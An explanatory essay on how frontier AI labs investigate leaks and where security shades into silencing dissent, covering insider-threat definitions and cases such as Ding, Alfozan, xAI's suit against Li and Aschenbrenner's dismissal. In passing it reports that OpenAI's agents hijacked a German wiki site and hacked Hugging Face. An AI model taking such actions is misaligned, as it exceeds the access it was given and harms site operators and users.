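# Leak investigations at frontier AI labs and the line between security and silencing dissent

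## What AI labs keep secret and who looks for leaks

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They keep much of their work confidential, and when something leaks they try to find out who leaked it. Suppose an employee emails an internal test report to an address outside the company. The employee may be spying for a foreign intelligence service, or may have mistyped a colleague's address. The employee may also be sending the report to a safety researcher, hoping that someone independent will examine a model before the company releases it too early. In all three cases the mail server's log would contain much the same information, including the sender, the file, the time and an address the company had not approved.

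Rex Booth, the chief information security officer of the software company SailPoint, commented in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malicious intent from a mistake or a hijacked account. He doesn't mention employees who deliberately disclose information to prevent harm. A leak investigation, a company's inquiry into who disclosed confidential information, can turn up any of these cases, and the company then has to decide which it has found.

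### The terms

A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of a company's confidential information, whatever the motive. An engineer who tells a journalist when a model will launch has leaked information, and so has a manager who pastes the date into a public calendar by mistake.

The term "insider threat" comes from the security industry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, which includes contractors and former staff. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider threat as the potential for such a person to use that access or understanding to harm the organisation, whether deliberately, negligently or accidentally. A researcher who copies files for a rival is an insider threat, and so is one who sends a sensitive document to a competitor because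 of a typing error, which is CISA's own example. The agency lists unauthorised disclosure alongside espionage and sabotage. Its definition is about harm to the organisation and makes no exception for a disclosure that harms the company but prevents greater harm to the public.

An objection is a concern about safety, security or governance that an employee raises inside or outside the company. For example, a researcher might write to her manager that the company released a model to customers before the safety tests had finished. An objection does not have to contain a secret or accuse anyone of breaking a rule. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, for instance, lists AI safety concerns separately from potential misconduct.

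A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as an engineer who tells a state attorney general that the company concealed a break-in. A protected disclosure is a report of this kind that the law forbids employers to punish. Whether a report is protected depends largely on who receives it. Retaliation is punishment of an employee because of a protected disclosure or an objection, such as when a director strikes a researcher off the bonus list because she complained about the tests. Whether a punishment is retaliation depends on the reason for it, since a company may also dismiss a critic for something it would have dismissed anyone for.

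One person can fit all five descriptions. Suppose an employee complains to the board that the company guards its models badly, gets no answer, and then sends the complaint to a regulator with a confidential attachment she had no permission to share. She has objected, leaked and blown the whistle. Under CISA's definition, she may also be an insider threat if the attachment could hurt the company. If the company fires her for the complaint rather than the attachment, she has suffered retaliation too. These categories also overlap in real cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company told him that a security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that, if this is true, it sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower.

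### What the labs protect

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and safety work of no competitive value. This distinction suggests sorting a lab's secrets by whether disclosure would hurt the public, the company's competitive position, or only its reputation.

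Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and warned that a thief would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. The company loses what it spent on training, and the public is put at risk because the thief can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. An employee who wants to warn people about a model hardly ever needs to send them its weights, so a deliberate leak of weights is difficult to explain as dissent.

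Training methods and model designs are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that draws on the judgment of twenty experts, points out that a stolen weights file gives the thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance. Some of the best ideas fit into a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that one could get out through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

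Disclosing a method hurts the company's lead over its rivals. The effect on the public is less clear, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that question open. Cheap techniques for improving a finished model could help a small group make a freely available model more dangerous. But many methods make AI generally better or less expensive, and people disagree about whether those should spread.

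Product plans are a simpler matter. OpenAI has advertised for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, whose duties include investigating "suspected leaks" about unreleased products, prototypes and confidential hardware. Such leaks do the public little harm, but a rival who hears of a device a year early can copy it, or time a launch to spoil the company's own.

Security flaws at a lab can hurt everyone, because they may let someone steal the model weights. They are also a proper subject for a warning, and the amount of detail disclosed matters more than the topic. An employee who tells a regulator that the company patches its servers months late gives a thief almost nothing, but a list of the unpatched servers would show a thief where to attack.

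Incident reports record failures, such as an intruder getting in or a model acting against its instructions. Keeping them secret can harm the public more than disclosing them. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), the journalist Beatrice Nolan describes a case in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, hijacked a German wiki site. According to Nolan, the company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed it. The wiki's operators and users had an obvious interest in hearing sooner, while disclosure mainly risked damage to OpenAI's reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Some incident reports are dangerous to publish, however, because they explain an attack well enough for a reader to repeat it.

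Leaks about internal disputes tend to damage a company's reputation and little else. Fortune (2025), citing reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, said that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam [Altman, the chief executive] leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Competitors can't use that remark to build anything, but it embarrasses Altman and helps people judge how far to trust him.

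OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit revealing trade secrets, with an exception for protected disclosures, and it cites the technology's implications for US national security. The distinction is workable for weights and training methods. It helps much less with an incident report or the minutes of a quarrel, which may be the only evidence for a concern and are confidential without being trade secrets in Saunders's sense. A single document can also contain both kinds of information, such as a slide deck with an embarrassing timeline on one page and a diagram of the company's servers on the next. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, the public did not at first know exactly what they had shared, and so could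 not tell whom it might have hurt.

### Why AI labs are a hard case

Like many companies, AI labs have valuable secrets and unhappy employees. But some of what a lab holds is also dangerous in the wrong hands. It could help someone attack a power grid, for example. This gives the lab a reason for secrecy beyond protecting its profits or reputation.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter about the limits on what lab staff can disclose, with six signing anonymously. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that the labs knew far more than outsiders about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how large the risks were, but had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with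 civil society. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, according to the letter, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone except the company. The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of limited use because they concern illegal activity, and many of the risks broke no law.

The signatories were parties to the dispute, and their letter lists demands rather than findings. Still, they accepted limits on disclosure. They agreed that companies may protect trade secrets, and that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, once an adequate one exists. Until then, or if the process failed, they wanted employees to be free to go public.

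Outsiders have gained a somewhat better view since then. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, verify its safety practices. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI gave METR and the research group Redwood Research six days of access. Nolan reports that critics complained OpenAI had given METR too little time and access to investigate. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI. Still, evaluators with six days of access will probably miss things that an employee sees over a year.

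Good security can worsen the shortage of informed people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting methods. The company limits what each person can learn, so that few people have the whole picture. A spy then learns less, but so does a conscientious employee who is trying to work out whether the parts add up to a danger.

### Who investigates

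CISA recommends that organisations set up a threat management team to spot and assess insider threats. CISA's *Human Resources' Role In Preventing Insider Threats* (2024) lists members from human resources, information technology, information security, physical security and the legal department. Guidance the agency issued in January 2026 adds operations staff and outsiders such as police, hired investigators and mental health professionals, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Companies arrange this differently, but the division of labour is fairly standard.

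The security team looks for leaks. Another job notice, for OpenAI's *Insider Risk Detection Engineer*, lists the duties as analysing data from many sources for unusual activity, running the controls that keep sensitive files from leaving the company, leading investigations with the lawyers and human resources, and writing reports for senior management. Investigators normally answer to a head of security, who answers to an executive.

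Human resources knows the person's history and carries out any discipline. CISA asks human resources staff to watch for past reprimands and for signs of stress, including "unmet expectations", that could make an insider more likely to do harm. An employee who expected the company to keep its safety promises might fit that description. Human resources also handles departures that end badly, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA added material on them when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. Employees often take their complaints to human resources, but the department answers to management.

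Company lawyers advise on what the company may search and whom it may lawfully punish. The head of the legal department usually reports to the chief executive, but the lawyers' client is the company as a whole, so they don't represent the employees they question.

Executives decide on dismissals and answer to the board of directors, which answers to the company's owners. The board can order an inquiry, but everyone else in the chain works, directly or not, for the executives. This arrangement is sensible for a theft, where the executives and the company share the same interest, but awkward when the leaked document criticises the executives.

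At OpenAI, some of the people who look for leaks also receive complaints. OpenAI says that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of potential legal or policy violations, and that certain issues may also go to the board's Audit Committee. Since April 2024, employees have been able to raise concerns anonymously through a channel called the Integrity Line. OpenAI's October 2024 policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibits personnel from trying to identify anyone who does so. That protection is for reports made through the Integrity Line, and if an employee sends the same concern to an outside researcher with a confidential page attached, leak investigators are responsible for identifying her.

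## Genuine insider threats: theft, spying and sale of secrets

Employees sometimes steal from AI companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the computers the company uses to train its models. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recording device in a room where executives met. The US government suspected both men of serving a foreign state. Two judges have since said the government lacked the evidence for this, although the judge in the Google case agreed that prosecutors had proved the theft.

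### Types of insider threat

CISA sorts insider threats mainly by intent. A negligent insider knows the security rules but ignores them, such as by letting a stranger follow her through a locked door or losing a drive full of company files. An accidental insider makes an honest mistake, such as clicking on a link that installs malicious software. A malicious insider deliberately does harm, for personal benefit or because of a grievance. An employee who leaks because she is angry about a broken safety promise fits that description fairly well, so the label "malicious" doesn't settle whether she was wrong to leak.

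Some malicious insiders work with outsiders. CISA calls these collusive threats and notes that criminals often recruit the insider. States also recruit insiders. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes a case in which prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, and giving it to Saudi officials. This leak endangered the users more than Twitter. Prosecutors also accused one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges.

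An outsider can also force an employee to help through blackmail or threats against relatives abroad. A coerced insider may have no grievance against the company and gain nothing from the theft.

### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI found a listening device in a conference room on September 30, 2026. According to the criminal complaint, which ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises, it was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and within days it filmed him going in and checking behind the television.

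The complaint also cites circumstantial evidence. It says Alfozan had repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about the company's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, and had left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building with his wallet, identification and a second recording device inside. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also accuse him of using his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that allows live listening and encrypts what it stores. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace its origin. It referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on October 9. OpenAI fired him the same day.

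If the allegations are true, the recording was deliberate and is hard to see as a protest. But the complaint doesn't specify what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

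Officials' descriptions of the case went well beyond the charge. When it became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to a global race for superintelligence, and the US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology". Prosecutors then cited Alfozan's Saudi connections in court to argue that he might flee. They said he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on October 12 for himself, his wife and their baby son. They also pointed to frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a new AI project. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays an article in WIRED, says that in May this person told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly replied "100", meaning he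 agreed.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, asked, "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and on October 19 ordered Alfozan to stay in jail. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and son's plane tickets and that, after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military had booked them another. The defence answered that the military member was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

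All of this bears on whether Alfozan would turn up for trial, but it is weaker evidence about why he would have hidden a recorder. A job offer from home and a consulate's help for a jailed citizen are compatible with spying but could also happen without it. In a motion filed by late November, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that the motion "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete."

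On November 24, Judge Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan was to put up half the sum, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

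### Copied files at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding's case has gone further through the courts. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the theft of over 1,200 documents and 105 trade secrets. The files included chip blueprints and described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

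Meanwhile, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, writing that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

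Google took a long time to notice. The indictment alleges that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of a Google building so that he would appear to be at work. In early December 2023 Google caught him uploading files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. The investigator accepted his explanation. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned, at the end of the month, that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

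The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Both offences cover stealing secrets, but economic espionage also requires that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Ding's lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that they were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

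In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but let his seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

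Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, while the appeals were pending, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

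In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li over a similar alleged theft, this one involving an American rival rather than a Chinese start-up. According to the complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system, and resigned a few days later. xAI says that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. It found the copying about two weeks after he left, when it reviewed its security software's records, and says that Li admitted to it at a meeting with his lawyer present.

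In September 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file a new one, because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct. A rival may appear to benefit from a theft without having asked for the files or used them. The accusations against Li come from xAI, which was suing him and competing with his next employer, but if he made the admission xAI describes, it would be strong evidence that he copied the files.

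### Betting on company news

An employee can also profit from a secret without sending it to anyone. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, which are websites such as Polymarket where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. A spokesperson confirmed that company policy bars employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

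OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the bets, so outsiders cannot check the accusation. People on these markets bet on when OpenAI will release products, and many employees know the dates in advance. The data company Unusual Whales told WIRED that thirteen new accounts bet a total of roughly $300,000 on the correct outcome in the two days before OpenAI launched its web browser. That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't show who owned the accounts, and nothing public connects them to the dismissed employee.

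Unlike in Ding's case, no technology leaves the company, and the harm falls mainly on the people on the other side of the bet. A large, well-timed bet can still reveal a launch date to anyone who watches the market.

### A disputed exit from Thinking Machines

When people move between competing labs, each lab may give a different reason for the move. Barret Zoph left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by Mira Murati, who had also left OpenAI, and became its chief technology officer. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with him. Within about an hour, Simo announced that Zoph and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI.

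WIRED then reported, citing an unnamed source, that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph rejected the suggestion of misconduct, telling the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines had fired him only after learning that he had decided to leave, and that it had never given him unethical conduct as the reason. Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company didn't share Murati's concerns about him.

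Everyone in this dispute had an interest in their own version. Thinking Machines was losing three senior people to OpenAI and would look better if it had dismissed one of them for cause. OpenAI had a reason to defend the person it was hiring, and Zoph had his reputation to protect. The public has seen no log, document or court filing that would settle the matter. It is also unclear what confidential information Zoph allegedly shared. If he told OpenAI that some colleagues were unhappy and might move with him, Thinking Machines could call that confidential, but it would be much less serious than handing over a training method.

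The case has two of the features that make Ding's look so clear, a rival company and a personal benefit (a new job). But without evidence that anything was passed to the rival, these features fit an ordinary resignation just as well. Researchers at AI labs change employers often, and most of the companies that would want to hire them are competitors.

### Insiders and model weights

None of these cases is publicly known to involve the theft of model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed its weights, source code or customer data. Ding took designs for computing systems, which are less like weights than like the training methods and model designs that RAND's 2026 report describes as hard to guard.

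RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* nevertheless treats insiders as a serious route to the weights. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get at them, including bribing an employee, extorting one, and getting the attacker's own candidate hired by the lab. The report also ranks attackers in five levels of capability, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and puts insider threats at the third level, with organised cybercrime groups. An employee without great hacking skill can belong there because she already has access that an outsider would have to gain.

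These routes can also combine. A state that fails to break in from outside can look for someone who already has a password, and that person may not know whom she is helping. This is one reason RAND doesn't rely on spotting bad employees. It recommends that labs keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software through which people use the models so that even authorised users can't easily copy the weights out. It also calls for an insider threat programme, but the other measures work the same way whether the user is a spy, a blackmail victim or an engineer about to make a mistake, so a lab can reduce much of the danger to its weights without judging anyone's motives.

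That is harder to do with what these employees allegedly took or tried to take. An engineer who works on Google's data centres has to read how they are built, and executives need somewhere to talk to each other.

### What the clear cases have in common

In the clearest cases, the insider stood to gain, or the information went to a foreign government or was meant for a rival business. Ding wanted to run his own company, Li allegedly had a job waiting at a competitor, and Abouammo passed information to Saudi officials. The dismissed OpenAI employee apparently wanted to make money from bets. Alfozan's case is less clear because prosecutors have pointed to a possible recipient but haven't charged him with acting for one.

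Ding and, according to xAI, Li also copied material in bulk, which a warning to a regulator would seldom require. Neither the charges nor the published accounts of these cases describe an employee who first complained to a manager, the board or a regulator about a danger and then disclosed information to prove it. That isn't surprising, because a thief has little to gain from drawing attention to himself. Several of these employees also allegedly hid what they were doing, but concealment is weak evidence of theft, since a whistleblower who fears for her job will also hide what she is doing.

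An employee without any of these features may still be a threat. Public cases are those in which a company caught someone and had enough evidence to act. Copying thousands of pages leaves records for investigators to find, so bulk copying is probably more common among thieves who get caught than among thieves in general. A careful spy might take one page a month, or memorise it, and the employee who bet on prediction markets may have needed to know only a date.

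The gain can also come much later, or stay hidden. Ding uploaded files for months before he founded Zhisuan, so an investigator looking at him in the summer of 2022 would have found no company of his and perhaps no recipient. Negligent employees gain nothing and may copy only one file, but a rival who receives it by mistake can still use it. A coerced employee may be acting against her own interests.

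An employee who raises a safety objection may still have leaked or sold secrets. People can be right about a safety problem and still take a bribe, and a spy who understood whistleblower law might file a complaint to make the company afraid of investigating him. A sincere critic can also give a document to someone she trusts, who passes it on to a competitor. If a researcher complains in March that her company's safety tests are inadequate and sells a training method in April, the sale is theft even if the complaint deserves an answer.

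## The April 2024 dismissals at OpenAI and what counts as a leak

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It has not publicly accused either man of selling anything or of helping a rival or a foreign state. Aschenbrenner says his "leak" was a planning document he sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also says OpenAI would have given him only a warning if he hadn't already been in trouble for taking a memo about poor security to the board. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure. Izmailov has apparently never discussed the matter in public.

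The technology news site The Information broke the story, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation. It reported that the two men had lost their jobs over alleged leaks, but that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Silicon UK, summarising the same report, added that the firings followed an internal investigation. Hemmadi (2024) noted in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner have since agreed that the company dismissed him and gave a leak as the reason, but they disagree about whether that was the whole reason.

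The firings came five months after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, with the support of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever apologised for his part, according to Fortune (2024). Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a board-led investigation cleared him. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which studied how to control AI systems far smarter than people. Izmailov had also spent time on safety work. Within weeks of the firings, Sutskever and Leike left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

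This timing makes a political motive plausible but doesn't establish one. A company that has just been through a boardroom fight has good reason to worry about leaks, and its managers may also distrust people who were close to the losing side. OpenAI denies that the fight was about safety, citing an independent review that it said had found that the old board did not act out of concern about "product safety or security", as Fortune reported in May 2024. A New Yorker investigation later described memos by Sutskever and others that alleged a pattern of deception by Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Those memos help explain why the two camps distrusted each other, but they provide little evidence about what Aschenbrenner sent to whom.

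### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his account in June 2024, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel introduced him as a friend. That same day, Aschenbrenner released a series of essays urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and better protect its AI secrets, and he was about to launch an investment firm. He therefore had an interest in saying that OpenAI had punished him for warning about foreign spies, but he also volunteered several unflattering details.

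By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important training methods. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of people in leadership, and says most of them called it helpful.

A few weeks later, he says, OpenAI had a major security incident, which he didn't describe. The incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security.

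He then received an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR representative told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he probably wasn't at his "most diplomatic". HR may have had a legitimate worry, since American employers may not exclude people because of their nationality, and a memo that treated Chinese colleagues as suspects would be a proper matter for HR. Neither side has published the memo, so outsiders can't tell whether it did that. But the same worry would apply equally to the copies he gave to colleagues and managers, and he says the warning was for going to the board.

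Patel suggested in the company's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. Many companies would dislike an employee writing directly to directors, and a detailed account of security weaknesses is itself sensitive. But as Patel also pointed out, OpenAI's board was there to check whether the company was keeping to its mission. It could hardly do that if it heard only from the executives it was supervising.

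During the fight over Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner did not, though he says he was pressured to. He says he thought the board should probably go, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. He also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and questioned whether it should build AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He says OpenAI still promoted him a few months before it fired him, and that Sutskever's praise supported the promotion.

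In spring 2024 the company pulled him aside to talk with a lawyer, and he says the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, and whether the government should be involved in it. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing during the November events and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. If OpenAI was looking for whoever had leaked details of the boardroom fight, it had reason to ask what he was doing at the time. It is harder to see how his opinion on the government's role would help identify a leaker.

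The investigators talked to a couple of his colleagues, and then the company fired him. He says the company found the leak by going through all of his "digital artifacts" from his time there.

### The document and the reasons for the firing

The alleged leak was Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document on the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He says he spent a day on it in 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but he says the outsiders couldn't open it. He shared the file from his OpenAI account as an ordinary Google Doc and didn't try to hide it.

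When Leopold Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI on what was confidential in the document, the company cited a single line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He says OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment, and that Altman says this sort of thing in public all the time.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI gave two further grounds. One was that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation, because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed the ideas with some outside researchers. He says he forgot because it had mattered so little to him and more than six months had passed. An investigator might reasonably doubt this, since Google had been misled when it took Linwei Ding at his word. But a Google Doc normally lists the people it has been shared with, so OpenAI could probably have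 checked the recipients itself.

The other ground was that he had engaged on policy in a way the company didn't like. The company cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project, and a private message sent to a colleague five or six months earlier. As he describes it, this ground concerns an opinion. Telling someone at a think tank that governments will take over AGI discloses nothing confidential unless the speaker supports the claim with facts from inside the company.

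All three grounds come from Aschenbrenner's account, and OpenAI may have described them differently or had others. He also says the company told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because he had already received a warning over the security memo. He sometimes calls the memo "a major reason" for his dismissal, but when Patel asked about it, he said the leak allegation concerned only the document for the outside researchers.

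If that is right, OpenAI dismissed him because of the warning and the document together. He had stayed for months after the warning and been promoted, and the document alone would have led only to a warning. Employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first, which is reasonable if the first offence was real. His first offence was telling the board about a security problem. If OpenAI had no good reason to punish that, it dismissed him partly for raising an objection, even if he also broke a confidentiality rule.

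Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and says that if Aschenbrenner's statements are true and complete, the leak claim is "at best a pretext". He describes the search of Aschenbrenner's files as a fishing expedition and argues that if it found nothing worse, Aschenbrenner must have been unusually careful. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Aschenbrenner has disclosed everything the search found. Mowshowitz himself warns that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story.

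### OpenAI's reply and the 2023 breach

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer in July 2024, in response to a New York Times report that The Star also published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to two unnamed people, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's printing of the report, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and that no customer or partner data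 had been stolen.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. In a longer version of her statement, which Hollingworth quoted in Cyber Daily, she mentioned his descriptions of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident", and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it "before he joined the company".

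That last point is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early 2023 breach was the incident in Aschenbrenner's story. He says his incident happened after he had joined OpenAI and written the memo. He also says that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", when a new employee's first shares vest. Companies commonly set the cliff at one year, and if OpenAI did so, he can't have joined much before April 2023, when staff heard about the breach. The transcript of Patel's interview now has a footnote at this point saying that an item once linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

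So he was probably referring to a different incident, later in 2023, that OpenAI has never described in public, though he may have got the order of events wrong. Fortune and others repeated that the breach had led to the memo, and many readers will have concluded that OpenAI had answered his story. If a second incident prompted him to go to the board, Bourgeois could be entirely right about the first without having addressed the second.

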